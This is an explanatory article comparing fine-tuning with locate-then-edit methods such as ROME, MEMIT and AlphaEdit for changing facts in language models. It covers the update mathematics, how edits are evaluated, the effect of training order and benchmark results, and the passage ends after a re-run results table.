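# Fine-tuning versus locate-then-edit methods for changing facts in language models

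## What is knowledge editing, and why was fine-tuning thought to be bad at it?

Knowledge editing, or model editing, means changing a trained language model's output about particular facts while leaving the rest of its behaviour unchanged. From 2022 on, most researchers in the field thought that fine-tuning, which trains the model further on the new facts, did this far worse than specialised methods that first find the weights behind a fact and then compute new values for them. In *Fine-Tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that fine-tuning lost because researchers had run it badly, training the model on one edit at a time without returning to earlier ones, and that fine-tuning done in the ordinary way beats the specialised methods.

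Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, and an edit replaces (*s*, *r*, *o*) with (*s*, *r*, *o′*). *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a GPT model that completes "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle" and is edited to answer "Paris" instead. Changing that one completion is easy, but the model should also give the new answer when the question is reworded, keep other Seattle landmarks in Seattle, and still write fluent English. Edits may be requested all at once, so that a single optimisation can handle them jointly (batch editing), or over time, so that the model must keep every earlier edit while taking on the next (sequential or lifelong editing).

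### Locate, then edit

Each layer of a transformer has an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, or MLP, which works on each position separately. The MLP consists mainly of two large matrices. The first expands the incoming vector, a nonlinear function follows, and the second, called the down-projection, shrinks the result back down so that the layer can add it to the model's running state. Locate-then-edit methods treat the down-projection *W* as a key-value memory, in which the input vector *k* is a key and the output vector *v* = *Wk* is the value stored under it. On this view, the key for "Space Needle" retrieves a value that encodes properties of the Space Needle, including its city.

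To choose which layer to edit, Meng and colleagues devised causal tracing, which runs the model three times on the same prompt. The first run is normal, and all the internal activations are recorded. The second adds random noise to the subject's tokens, which disrupts the prediction. The third repeats the noisy run but restores one activation, at one layer and one token, to its clean value. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that activation matters for the fact. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), the noise cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the feed-forward blocks contributed much more than attention did (a peak of 6.6 points against 1.6). Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward blocks in the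 middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model reads the end of its name, so they edited there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) later questioned whether causal tracing shows where to edit, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*

Once the layer is chosen, the method needs a key and a value. The key is the activation entering the down-projection at the subject's last token, averaged over several short random prefixes so that it does not depend on one context. The value is a vector that replaces the block's output at that token, and gradient descent adjusts it until the model predicts "Paris". In the original method, a penalty also keeps the model's continuation of "Space Needle is a" close to what it was. Like fine-tuning, these methods use gradient descent, but only to find the value, not to change the weights.

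Writing the vector into the weights is a regularised least-squares problem. Let the columns of *K*₁ be the keys of the facts to change and those of *V*₁ the values they should produce, and let *K*₀ and *V*₀ hold the keys and values to preserve. The method looks for the change Δ that minimises

$$\|(W+\Delta)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \|(W+\Delta)K_0 - V_0\|^2 .$$

Since *W* already maps *K*₀ to *V*₀, the second term equals ‖Δ*K*₀‖², a penalty on disturbing the old associations. Write *R* = *V*₁ − *WK*₁ for the gap between the values wanted and the values the matrix now gives. Setting the derivative to zero yields Δ(*K*₀*K*₀ᵀ + *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ) = *RK*₁ᵀ, and so

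$$\Delta = R K_1^{T}\left(K_0K_0^{T} + K_1K_1^{T}\right)^{-1}.$$

Nobody has a list of everything a model knows, so Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, estimate *K*₀*K*₀ᵀ from 100,000 activations on Wikipedia text and multiply it by a constant. A larger constant preserves more of the model's old behaviour but weakens the edits.

ROME, the method from the 2022 paper on locating facts, writes one fact into one layer and requires the new key to produce the new value exactly. MEMIT, from the mass-editing paper, replaces that requirement with the least-squares form above, takes thousands of facts at once and spreads the change over several layers (3 to 8 in the six-billion-parameter GPT-J). AlphaEdit (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) projects the change onto directions in which the preserved keys have almost no component, so that Δ*K*₀ is close to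 zero, and adds a term to protect earlier edits. The three methods are closely related. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts separate weights on the terms for new and old facts, and recovers ROME when the weight on the new facts goes to infinity and AlphaEdit when the weight on the old facts does.

### Fine-tuning on the same task

Fine-tuning skips all of this. Given a prompt *p* and a new answer made up of tokens *o′*₁, *o′*₂ and so on, it adjusts the weights by gradient descent to lower

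$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta\left(o'_t \mid p, o'_{<t}\right).$$

Fine-tuning doesn't require a covariance matrix or labels marking which words are the subject. But its loss has no term for any fact other than the one being edited. Whether the model keeps its other knowledge and abilities depends on which weights can change, how much they change, and what else is in the training data.

Three variants of fine-tuning come up repeatedly. FT-M uses this loss to train one layer's feed-forward block, counting errors on every token of the answer but not on the prompt. AdaLoRA freezes the original weights and trains small low-rank matrices added to them, adjusting their rank during training. FT-L trains the same block as FT-M but uses an unusual loss, which sources describe differently. Yang and colleagues write that it trains only on the last token of the answer. According to *A Comprehensive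 Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024), the survey that proposed FT-M, it raises the probability of all the answer's tokens at once in the model's prediction at a single position, the last token.

For a one-token answer such as "Paris", both accounts describe ordinary training. Now suppose the edit moves the Space Needle to Kuala Lumpur, and each word is one token. In Yang and colleagues' account, the model is trained to predict only "Lumpur". In the survey's account, it is trained to predict both "Kuala" and "Lumpur" as the next word. Neither method teaches it to produce the whole name in order. The survey's account is probably more reliable, because it is more specific and the survey offered FT-M as a remedy for exactly this fault.

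### Datasets and scores

ZsRE, the older of the two standard datasets, consists of questions with real answers, such as who made the artwork *Gideon's Way* (John Creasey). Each comes with a paraphrase and an unrelated question to check for side effects. Meng, Bau and colleagues found this check insensitive, because damage tends to affect closely related subjects and a random question is rarely about one. In response, they built CounterFact, which has 21,919 records. Each contains a false statement to edit into the model, to which the model initially assigns a low probability. A record typically has two reworded prompts and ten "neighbourhood" prompts about other subjects for which the original answer is still correct. If the edit moves a Seattle building to another city, for example, these could be about other buildings in Seattle. Some reworded prompts begin with an irrelevant sentence,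 which makes them harder than plain paraphrases. Yang and colleagues add WikiBigEdit, a 2025 benchmark of factual edits, and draw 3,000 edits from each of the three datasets.

Studies of knowledge editing now use similar measures, though the names vary. Reliability (or efficacy) is the share of edits for which the model gives the new answer to the edit prompt, and generalization is the share for which it does so on a reworded prompt. Specificity (or locality) measures whether facts that weren't meant to change stay the same. Fluency is an entropy score that drops when the model's text becomes repetitive. Capability, which came into use later, is the average score on general benchmarks after editing. Yang and colleagues use five benchmarks, covering general knowledge, open questions, sentiment, translation and grade-school mathematics.

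Editing results depend a good deal on how success is counted. On CounterFact, the ROME and MEMIT papers count an edit from "Seattle" to "Paris" as successful once "Paris" is more probable than "Seattle", even if the model would output a third word. The conventional token-by-token check has a different flaw. It uses teacher forcing, which means the evaluator feeds the model the correct answer so far before each prediction. If the edit changes "Seattle" to "Kuala Lumpur", the evaluator checks the first word, then supplies "Kuala" regardless of what the model predicted, and checks the next word. A model that would have answered "Seattle" gets "Lumpur" right and receives half the marks. In real use, an early mistake carries over into everything after it, and the model has to end the answer without being given its length.

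For this reason, Yang and colleagues let the model generate freely from its own previous tokens, following the WILD evaluation framework from *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025). Published figures for the same method can differ widely. Fang and colleagues reported 94.5% efficacy for AlphaEdit on ZsRE after 2,000 edits to LLaMA-3 8B, whereas Yang and colleagues measured 64.5% reliability after 3,000 edits to the instruction-tuned version. The extra edits may account for some of the difference, so comparing these two figures does not isolate the effect of scoring.

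### How fine-tuning got its reputation

Fine-tuning initially had a good reputation for knowledge editing. In *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models*, Zhu, Rawat and colleagues (2020) proposed the task of modifying facts stored in a transformer's weights and concluded that constrained fine-tuning, which limits how much the weights can change, was effective at it.

The ROME paper changed the picture. Its plain fine-tuning baseline (FT) trained a single down-projection matrix and stopped once the loss fell to 0.03; a second version (FT+L) added a cap on the change to each weight. These were not careless baselines: Meng and colleagues searched over layers, and over values of the cap, on 50 examples. The MEMIT paper swapped the cap for weight decay (FT-W) and made 10,000 edits, and the AlphaEdit paper ran fine-tuning on a newer model. Their CounterFact results, in per cent:

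| Model and edits | Method | New object beats old | Same, reworded prompt | Neighbours unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, one at a time | FT | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| | FT+L | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| | ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J, 10,000 edits | FT-W | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 |
| | MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |
| LLaMA-3 8B, 2,000 edits | FT | 83.3 | 67.8 | 46.6 |
| | AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |

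Fine-tuning could learn the edits, but it also changed facts about other subjects. After an edit that moved the Space Needle to Paris, the model placed much of the rest of Seattle there too. Capping the weight changes fixed most of this, but the model then failed on more than half the reworded prompts. The problem was hardly noticeable on ZsRE, which has a cruder test of side effects, since plain fine-tuning of GPT-2 XL reached 99.6% efficacy, compared with 99.8% for ROME.

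Fine-tuning also damaged the model's writing. After 10,000 edits, FT-W had lowered GPT-J's fluency score from 622 to 294, which Meng and colleagues called "complete generation failure", while MEMIT left it at 620. But in the same paper, FT-W did far better than ROME on 10,000 ZsRE edits, with a combined score of 42.1 against ROME's 2.6, though MEMIT scored 50.8. Meng and colleagues thought this was probably because fine-tuning applied its objective only once, while ROME had to make its edits one after another.

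Later papers reused the baseline with few changes. *Neighboring Perturbations of Knowledge Editing on Large Language Models* (2024) used Meng and colleagues' re-implementation because Zhu and colleagues had published no code. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) ran a norm-constrained version through EasyEdit, a toolkit that packages earlier methods with their released code and settings. The long list of papers in which fine-tuning loses is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because many of them tested much the same recipe. Although the view that fine-tuning is bad at editing has been challenged, Liu and colleagues (2026) still introduce it as a method that often makes the model forget what it knew.

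There were signs well before 2025 that fine-tuning could edit facts well. In the survey that proposed FT-M, fixing the loss alone raised edit success on ZsRE with Llama-2 7B from 53.9% for FT-L to nearly 100% for FT-M. FT-M scored higher than both ROME and MEMIT and changed unrelated answers less than either.

Gangadhar and Stratos (2024) argued for fine-tuning in *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*. They trained GPT-J on 10,000 edits jointly, with two changes to naive fine-tuning. First, they computed the loss only on the answer, not on the prompt as well. Second, they added to each edit 15 copies of the prompt with random text in front, which is usual practice in the field, and 20 random facts that were meant to stay unchanged, for 360,000 training examples in all. On CounterFact, the combined score (the harmonic mean of efficacy, generalization and locality) rose from 52.8 for naive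 fine-tuning to 86.5, about the same as MEMIT's 85.8. On ZsRE, it reached 62.0 against MEMIT's 50.8, and the change to the loss was enough by itself to beat MEMIT.

Most of the gain on CounterFact came from the unrelated facts, which nearly doubled locality, from 38% to 72%. Defenders of MEMIT could fairly object that these facts came from the dataset's own training split, so the model practised something close to the locality test, though Gangadhar and Stratos did filter out the facts used for evaluation. ROME still scored higher than fine-tuning on single CounterFact edits, 89.2 to 83.1. The fine-tuning recipe also badly damaged the model's prose, lowering fluency to 352. Adding a language-modelling loss on Wikipedia text restored fluency to 609 and lowered the combined score by less than two points. Gangadhar and Stratos did not test the edited model's general capabilities, and they named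 preserving them as the next step.

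## What was wrong with the way fine-tuning was run?

Gangadhar and Stratos trained on all their edits together, which was unusual. When Yang and colleagues examined the code behind earlier fine-tuning baselines, they found that it typically trained on one edit until the model had learned it, moved on to the next, and never went back. They call this a depth-first pipeline. Ordinary training uses a breadth-first pipeline, which passes over the whole dataset repeatedly. In outline:

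```
Depth-first
for each edit:
    repeat until the model has learned it:
        update the weights using this edit alone

Breadth-first
for each epoch:
    shuffle the edits and split them into mini-batches
    for each mini-batch:
        update the weights using the average gradient of its edits
```

The two pipelines can use the same number of updates and differ only in their order. Training on each of 1,000 edits for 25 steps before moving to the next takes 25,000 updates, and so do 25 epochs over the same edits with one edit per update. Researchers chose the first order, called depth-first, because they pictured edit requests arriving one by one.

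A made-up example with two facts shows why the order matters. Suppose the whole memory is a vector *w* of two numbers, both starting at zero, and the output for a key *k* is the dot product *w*·*k*. The first fact has the key (1, 0), the second has the key (0.6, 0.8), and the correct output for both is 1.

Depth-first training fits the first fact and reaches *w* = (1, 0). The answer to the second key is then 0.6, 0.4 too low. Gradient descent corrects this by moving *w* along the second key to (1.24, 0.32). The second answer is now right, but the first has risen from 1 to 1.24 because the two keys overlap.

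Alternating between the two facts repairs this. The error in the first answer falls from 0.24 to 0.086 in the second round and shrinks by 64% in every round after that. The vector converges to (1, 0.5), which gives the correct answer for both keys. The memory could therefore store both facts, but a single pass did not reach the solution. Language models are not linear, and thousands of edits can overlap at once, but the same kind of interference could occur in them.

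### The controlled test

To find out whether the order was to blame, Yang and colleagues ran four fine-tuning methods both ways on three models and two datasets, with one edit per update and all other settings fixed. Besides FT-L, FT-M and AdaLoRA, they tested RoseLoRA, which also trains low-rank matrices but forces their product to be sparse, so that it changes only a small selection of weights. The ZsRE results, in per cent, with depth-first on the left of each arrow and breadth-first on the right:

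| Method | LLaMA-3 8B reliability | LLaMA-3 8B capability | Mistral 7B reliability | Mistral 7B capability | Qwen2.5 7B reliability | Qwen2.5 7B capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-L | 0.0 → 0.0 | 15.0 → 23.5 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 15.7 → 15.4 | 0.1 → 0.1 | 23.7 → 29.7 |
| FT-M | 75.3 → 99.7 | 28.3 → 39.3 | 41.1 → 100.0 | 18.1 → 15.6 | 58.7 → 99.8 | 25.4 → 34.3 |
| AdaLoRA | 3.8 → 90.5 | 44.8 → 49.9 | 2.5 → 88.5 | 25.4 → 41.3 | 3.4 → 90.6 | 53.5 → 51.2 |
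| RoseLoRA | 0.3 → 1.0 | 57.1 → 57.4 | 0.2 → 4.1 | 45.2 → 43.8 | 0.0 → 0.4 | 58.7 → 58.6 |
| Unedited model | – | 57.3 | – | 44.8 | – | 58.5 |

The effect is very large for FT-M and AdaLoRA. It also appears on reworded prompts, where FT-M on LLaMA-3 improves from 67.2% to 91.8%, and on CounterFact, where AdaLoRA's reliability on the same model rises from 8.4% to 96.3%. Holding the other settings constant isolates this effect, but it does not show how well a depth-first run would do with a learning rate chosen to suit it.

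In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues split 1,000 ZsRE edits into five groups of 200, trained FT-M on them in order, and retested the earlier groups as training went on. By the end of the depth-first run, the model got 51% of the first group right and 71%, 76%, 86% and 96% of the next four, in order. The last group's high score suggests that the model learned each edit well enough at the time, and the lower scores for older groups are consistent with later edits overwriting earlier ones. With breadth-first training, all five groups improved together and finished between 97% and 99%. The experiment covers only FT-M, so it does not establish that AdaLoRA's far lower depth-first scores have the same cause.

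Changing the order did much less for the model's general abilities. Breadth-first FT-M succeeded on nearly every edit to LLaMA-3, but it left the model's capability at 39.3%, compared with 57.3% before editing. Yang and colleagues write that the breadth-first pipeline improves performance across all methods, yet switching to it lowered capability in 9 of the 24 combinations of method, model and dataset. Most of these drops were small, and the largest was from 49.9% to 39.3%, for AdaLoRA on LLaMA-3 with CounterFact.

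Yang and colleagues attribute the remaining damage to updating on one edit at a time. The gradient from a single edit reflects the peculiarities of that edit, and successive updates can move the weights in very different directions. Averaging over a mini-batch of *B* independently drawn edits divides the variance of the gradient by *B*. When they increased the batch size, still with breadth-first training on ZsRE, FT-M's capability rose above AdaLoRA's. AdaLoRA gained only modestly, which they think is because its low-rank design already restrains the updates.

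Larger batches also made the edits generalize less well to reworded prompts, slightly for FT-M and more noticeably for AdaLoRA. Yang and colleagues expect that training on several phrasings of each fact would make up for this. Their explanation of the capability gain is plausible, but another possible explanation is that the weights moved less, because at a fixed number of epochs a batch size of ten means a tenth as many updates as a batch size of one.

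### What the order does not explain

FT-L and RoseLoRA both scored almost nothing under either pipeline. RoseLoRA left LLaMA-3's capability almost unchanged, which suggests that it barely changed the model. FT-L cut the model's capability to 15% without teaching it any of the edits.

FT-L's loss is the likely cause. *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (2024) describes it much as the 2024 survey does, as raising the probability of all the answer's tokens at one position. Yang and colleagues add an end-of-sequence token to every target answer so that the model learns to stop. If this description of the loss is right, even a one-word answer such as "Paris" becomes a problem, because FT-L trains the model to produce "Paris" and the end-of-sequence token at the same position. This would help explain why FT-L scores zero here but made about half the edits in the survey, though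 the survey also used a different model.

Another group's results support the view that the loss matters in its own right. *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (2025) tested fine-tuning on unstructured edits, where the new knowledge is a passage of text rather than a triple. With LLaMA-3 8B, computing the loss on only the final prediction token gave scores more than 50% lower than computing it on all the target tokens. Wrapping the edits in the model's chat template, its format for conversations, also improved results in every setting tested.

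Yang and colleagues' table shows roughly how much of the failure came from the loss and how much from the training order. On LLaMA-3 with depth-first training, moving from FT-L to FT-M raises reliability from 0% to 75.3%, and then switching to breadth-first adds another 24.4 points. On Mistral, the same two steps add 41.1 and 58.9 points. Switching the order while keeping FT-L gains nothing. Moving from FT-L to FT-M changes more than the loss, because FT-L also limits how far the weights can move.

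So where a paper's only fine-tuning baseline was FT-L, a better order alone would not have fixed that baseline. It is hard to say how many papers this applies to. The baseline in *Neighboring Perturbations of Knowledge Editing on Large Language Models* appears to be FT-L, since it trains one layer under a norm constraint. FT-L was still in use at the end of 2025, when *Towards Effective Model Editing for LLM Personalization* ran it alongside FT-M. In their ICLR 2026 slides, Yang and colleagues trace the belief that fine-tuning edits poorly to other baselines, in the papers that introduced AlphaEdit and RLEdit (a method that trains a second network to produce the weight changes).

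Some of the oldest evidence against fine-tuning is unaffected by the ordering problem. The ROME paper tested its edits to GPT-2 XL one at a time, and the two pipelines are the same for a single edit. Plain fine-tuning still disturbed far more neighbouring facts than ROME did. Yang and colleagues' pipeline experiments cannot show whether breadth-first training fixes this, because they measure capability on general benchmarks rather than side effects on neighbouring facts.

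### When edits arrive one at a time

One objection to breadth-first training is that it changes the task. If users report errors day by day, a method that needs all the edits in advance is not doing sequential editing. *KLOD* (2026), which builds on Yang and colleagues' method, states that the breadth-first pipeline is not an online procedure and that it optimises all the edits jointly.

Yang and colleagues reply that real edits rarely arrive strictly one by one, and that breadth-first training can still add them incrementally when they do. This could mean retraining on all the edits so far whenever a new one arrives, or collecting requests in a buffer and training on each new batch.

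Retraining on everything requires the operator to keep all past edits, which are short texts, and a copy of the original weights that the method trains. For one down-projection matrix in LLaMA-3 8B, that copy takes about 0.2 GB. Yang and colleagues' full method took 0.27 seconds per edit for 3,000 ZsRE edits on this model, or about 13 minutes in all. If the time per edit stayed the same, retraining after every request would take a total of about 14 days by the 3,000th, while retraining after every 100 requests would take about three and a half hours. AlphaEdit, at 12.3 seconds per edit, needed about ten hours for the same 3,000. Retraining on everything is therefore practical only if the operator can wait for a batch of edits to fill up before the corrections take effect.

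Training only on the newest batch takes less computation, but each batch can overwrite the one before, which is the original problem on a larger scale. Grouping edits doesn't automatically help other methods either. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier editing methods degraded models more when they made ten edits per step, over 500 steps, than when they made one at a time. Other researchers besides Yang and colleagues have also avoided the strictest version of the task. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) reports that several editors outside the locate-then-edit family do not support updates of exactly one fact, and that their designers tuned them for larger steps.

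A single pass doesn't have to end in forgetting, either. The sequential variant of *CrispEdit* (2026), a depth-first fine-tuning method that restricts the direction of its updates, retains earlier edits. In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied RLEdit and UltraEdit, which stayed stable on LLaMA-3 8B over 20,000 edits made in 200 steps. Both methods rescale the gradients for each new batch using a running mean and variance from all the batches so far. Performance collapsed when Ma and colleagues removed this step. With rescaling, the second half of the sequence went better if the first half had come before it, the opposite of what we would expect if edits overwrote each other. Their analysis suggests that the rescaling, combined with a regularised regression, makes successive updates nearly orthogonal, so they interfere very little with each other. Depth-first order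 is therefore harmful mainly when the method does nothing to limit how much each update disturbs earlier edits.

### Joint optimisation also rescues locate-then-edit

Locate-then-edit methods suffer from the same problem when they make edits one at a time. On LLaMA-3 8B, Liu and colleagues found that sequential MEMIT and AlphaEdit broke down after about 2,000 edits, while batch editing still worked after 10,000. They then derived a sequential update that gives exactly the same weights as the batch solution at every step.

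Let *W*₀ be the original matrix, Δⱼ the total change after *j* edits, and *r*ⱼ = *v*ⱼ − *W*₀*k*ⱼ the gap to be closed for edit *j*. For the first *j* edits together, the least-squares solution given earlier becomes Δⱼ = *B*ⱼ*A*ⱼ⁻¹, where

$$A_j=\lambda_1\sum_{i=1}^{j}k_ik_i^{T}+\lambda_2K_0K_0^{T},\qquad B_j=\lambda_1\sum_{i=1}^{j}r_ik_i^{T},$$

and λ₁ and λ₂ weight the new facts and the old ones. A new edit adds one term to each sum. Substituting *B*ⱼ = Δⱼ*A*ⱼ and rearranging gives

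$$\Delta_{j+1}=\Delta_j+\lambda_1\left(r_{j+1}-\Delta_jk_{j+1}\right)k_{j+1}^{T}A_{j+1}^{-1}.$$

The bracket is the part of the gap that remains after earlier edits have acted on the new key. The inverse matrix reduces the change along directions used by earlier keys and the preserved knowledge. In the two-fact example, with a negligible weight on old knowledge, the second update is (0, 0.5). This moves *w* from (1, 0) directly to (1, 0.5), the solution that satisfies both facts, without revisiting the first fact.

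Existing sequential methods leave out parts of this formula. MEMIT, applied repeatedly, has no record of earlier edits in *A*. Methods such as AlphaEdit add the earlier keys to *A* but, as Liu and colleagues formulate them, omit the correction −Δⱼ*k*ⱼ₊₁. Liu and colleagues prove upper bounds on how much the norm of the weight matrix can grow after *t* edits in each case:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{no record of earlier edits:}\quad & \frac{C_r}{2\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}}\;t\\
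\text{earlier keys in } A\text{, no correction:}\quad & \frac{C_rC_k}{\alpha}\,(1+\log t)\\
\text{equivalent to batch:}\quad & \frac{C_rC_k}{\alpha}
\end{aligned}$$

*C*ᵣ and *C*ₖ are the largest sizes of the gaps and keys, λₘᵢₙ is the smallest eigenvalue of *K*₀*K*₀ᵀ, and α is a lower bound on how well the keys cover every direction. With no record of earlier edits, the matrix to invert doesn't grow, so every edit can add as much as the first. If *A* includes the earlier keys, *A* grows in proportion to the number of edits, so the *t*-th update shrinks like 1/*t* and the sum of the updates grows like log *t*. In the batch solution, *B* and *A* both grow in proportion to *t*, so their growth cancels.

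These are worst-case limits, and they assume that the gaps and keys stay bounded. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that both can grow with the weights as a model nears collapse. The weights can also grow under a constant bound. In their batch-equivalent version of MEMIT on Qwen3-8B, the norm of the first edited layer rose from 170 after 1,000 CounterFact edits to 212 after 10,000.

The editing results are nevertheless strong. After 1,000 single edits to Qwen3-8B, the new answer was the model's most probable one for 98.8% of edits on CounterFact and 94.8% on ZsRE. After 10,000 edits, these figures were 91.3% and 90.9%. Between the same two points on CounterFact, accuracy on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU fell only from 72.5% to 70.5%. Generalization was much weaker on CounterFact (49.0%) than on ZsRE (84.5%).

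These figures come from an implementation that keeps running totals of *A* and *B* and recomputes the weights from the original matrix each time. Unlike retraining by fine-tuning, it doesn't need a list of past edits. A faster implementation updates the inverse and the weights recursively. It made 10,000 edits to LLaMA-3 8B in about 9 hours, compared with 15 to 28 hours for the other locate-then-edit methods timed. But rounding errors build up in the faster version, and its success rates on Qwen3-8B fell to 81.2% on CounterFact and 83.9% on ZsRE.

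The equivalence also holds only when the method edits one layer, or several layers with independent objectives. In MEMIT's own multi-layer procedure, a change to an early layer alters the keys that reach later ones, so the running totals for those layers go out of date and the equivalence is no longer exact. Liu and colleagues tested this case on Qwen3-8B too, and the practical benefit remained. With target values computed from the original model, success after 10,000 edits was 89.7% on CounterFact and 88.8% on ZsRE, slightly below the batch method's 92.1% and 91.3%. Computing the targets from the current, edited model raised success to 93.8% and 98.3%.

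Liu and colleagues also included a fine-tuning baseline, which scored zero on every measure after only 300 edits on all three models they tried. For each edit, they created a new low-rank module, trained it and merged it into the model before starting the next. Yang and colleagues had argued against this depth-first training more than a year earlier. Because the baseline was trained this way, the comparison doesn't show whether jointly optimised locate-then-edit would beat jointly optimised fine-tuning.

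## Does fine-tuning really beat the specialised methods?

Yang and colleagues turned their findings into a method called LocFT-BF, short for localized fine-tuning with a breadth-first pipeline. It also uses mini-batches, computes the loss on every token of the answer, and trains only one part of the network. They chose that part for each model after testing every layer: the down-projection of layer 22 in LLaMA-3 8B, the down-projection of layer 6 in Qwen2.5 7B, and the whole of layer 23 in Mistral 7B. In LLaMA-3, that part has about 59 million of the model's 8 billion weights. *KLOD* gives the published settings as 25 epochs with batches of 100, so 3,000 edits take 750 updates.

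### The main benchmark

Yang and colleagues made 3,000 edits from each of their three datasets to each of the three models and compared LocFT-BF with six rivals. Three of these belong to the locate-then-edit family: MEMIT, AlphaEdit and RECT, which keeps only the largest relative weight changes. The others were RLEdit, UltraEdit and WISE, which stores edits in a separate side memory. ROME itself was not among them. The ZsRE results, in per cent:

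| Model (capability before editing) | Method | Reliability | Generalization | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B (57.3) | MEMIT | 26.2 | 23.3 | 25.7 |
| | AlphaEdit | 64.5 | 40.6 | 54.7 |
| | LocFT-BF | 99.0 | 75.8 | 57.0 |
| Mistral 7B (44.8) | MEMIT | 24.3 | 19.6 | 18.1 |
| | AlphaEdit | 3.3 | 3.0 | 15.1 |
| | LocFT-BF | 98.9 | 49.6 | 42.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B (58.5) | MEMIT | 39.6 | 32.1 | 47.9 |
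| | AlphaEdit | 2.7 | 2.3 | 16.3 |
| | LocFT-BF | 98.9 | 74.4 | 59.1 |

LocFT-BF had the highest reliability in all nine combinations of model and dataset, beating the runner-up by an average of 33.7 percentage points. The margin ranged from 5.5 points over AlphaEdit (LLaMA-3, CounterFact) to 58.5 over UltraEdit (Mistral, ZsRE). LocFT-BF also generalized best in six of the nine combinations. LLaMA-3 and Qwen kept almost all of their capability after editing, while Mistral lost two to three points.

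AlphaEdit did well only on LLaMA-3. Other groups have also seen it fail on Qwen models. In *KLOD*, its success rate on CounterFact with Qwen2.5 7B fell from 88% after 1,000 edits to zero after 3,000. In *CrispEdit*, which used a smaller Qwen model, AlphaEdit got at most 23% of edits right on any dataset when the prompt included a question-answering template.

The benchmark favours LocFT-BF in one respect, because it trained on all 3,000 edits together, while the other methods applied them in sequential batches, whose size Yang and colleagues tuned. The batch-equivalent version of MEMIT, which removes this disadvantage, came later, and nobody has yet compared it with LocFT-BF under the same conditions.

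LocFT-BF's weakest results were for generalization on CounterFact, where it reached 33.2% on LLaMA-3 and 11.8% on Qwen, against MEMIT's 48.5% and 40.9%. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the irrelevant text in front of the dataset's reworded prompts. For example, a question about which sport Dave Winfield plays starts with the name "Andrey Tcheboharev". MEMIT and AlphaEdit use random prefixes when they make an edit, which prepares them for such prompts. When LocFT-BF also trained on five prefixed copies of each prompt, its generalization rose to 50.9% on LLaMA-3, 49.7% on Mistral and 44.9% on Qwen, ahead of MEMIT on all three. Reliability and capability hardly changed.

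### More weights, more edits, larger models

Yang and colleagues also used LlamaFactory, a general fine-tuning library, to compare LocFT-BF with full fine-tuning, which trains every weight in the model. On ZsRE, full fine-tuning generalized to between 85% and 88% of reworded prompts, versus 71% to 79% for LocFT-BF. But it cut capability from 57.3% to 40.4% on LLaMA-3 and from 44.8% to 16.1% on Mistral. They conclude that full fine-tuning is too destructive to be practical. That doesn't fit their Qwen results, where capability didn't fall on ZsRE and fell by less than half a point on WikiBigEdit and five points on CounterFact.

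Changing the software had a large effect. LocFT-BF's generalization on CounterFact with LLaMA-3 was 33.2% in the original code and 71.5% in LlamaFactory, without prefixed copies. Yang and colleagues suggest this is partly because one program averages the loss over tokens and the other over edits. That difference can hardly matter on CounterFact, because both methods give the same gradient when answers are equally long, and *KLOD* found that only 40 of the 3,000 answers were longer than one token for LLaMA-3. *KLOD* also ran the original code and measured 53.0%, a third figure for what should be the same quantity. These figures differ so much that a lead of two or four points over MEMIT means little.

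Yang and colleagues used the method to make up to 100,000 ZsRE edits to LLaMA-3 and Qwen2.5 7B. Reliability stayed near 100% and the models retained their capabilities, though generalization declined. Models edited with RLEdit and UltraEdit lost capability sharply beyond 20,000 edits.

A full search for the best layer would have taken too much compute for larger models, so Yang and colleagues used either the same layer as in the 7B model or the layer at the same relative depth. Both choices gave reliability of about 99% after 1,000 edits. But generalization was lower in larger models, falling from 83.4% in the 7B model to 65.3% in the 72B model when the same layer was used throughout. After 100,000 edits to the 72B model, reliability was 99.8% and generalization was 57.6%, while capability had fallen from 64.8% to 62.5%.

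### A re-run with much lower scores

*CrispEdit*, which proposes a competing method, reports a re-run of LocFT-BF under the name LocBF-FT. The researchers made 3,000 edits to LLaMA-3 8B and asked each question twice, once in a template that presents it as a question to answer and once on its own. A language model, gpt-4o-mini, judged the answers. The researchers used GSM8K, a grade-school mathematics benchmark, to measure how well the edited model could still reason. The unedited model scored 73.5%.

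| Dataset | Method | Edit success, with template | Edit success, question alone | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZsRE | LocFT-BF | 69.5 | 25.2 | 75.5 |
| | AlphaEdit | 70.1 | 48.1 | 45.5 |
| | CrispEdit | 80.5 | 57.4 | 76.0 |
| CounterFact | LocFT-BF | 61.1 | 10.9 | 74.0 |
| | AlphaEdit | 74.9 | 50.5 | 37.5 |
| | CrispEdit | 79.4 | 38.4 | 76.5 |
| WikiBigEdit | LocFT-BF | 50.4 | 16.7 | 73.5 |
| | AlphaEdit | 72.9 | 73.9 | 58.0 |
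| | CrispEdit | 77.0 | 28.4 | 74.0 |

Here AlphaEdit makes edits at least as well as LocFT-BF on every dataset, and much better when the question is asked on its own. It also does far more damage to the model's mathematical ability. The maths test had only 200 problems, so differences of a few points are noise, but a drop of 28 points is too large to explain that way.

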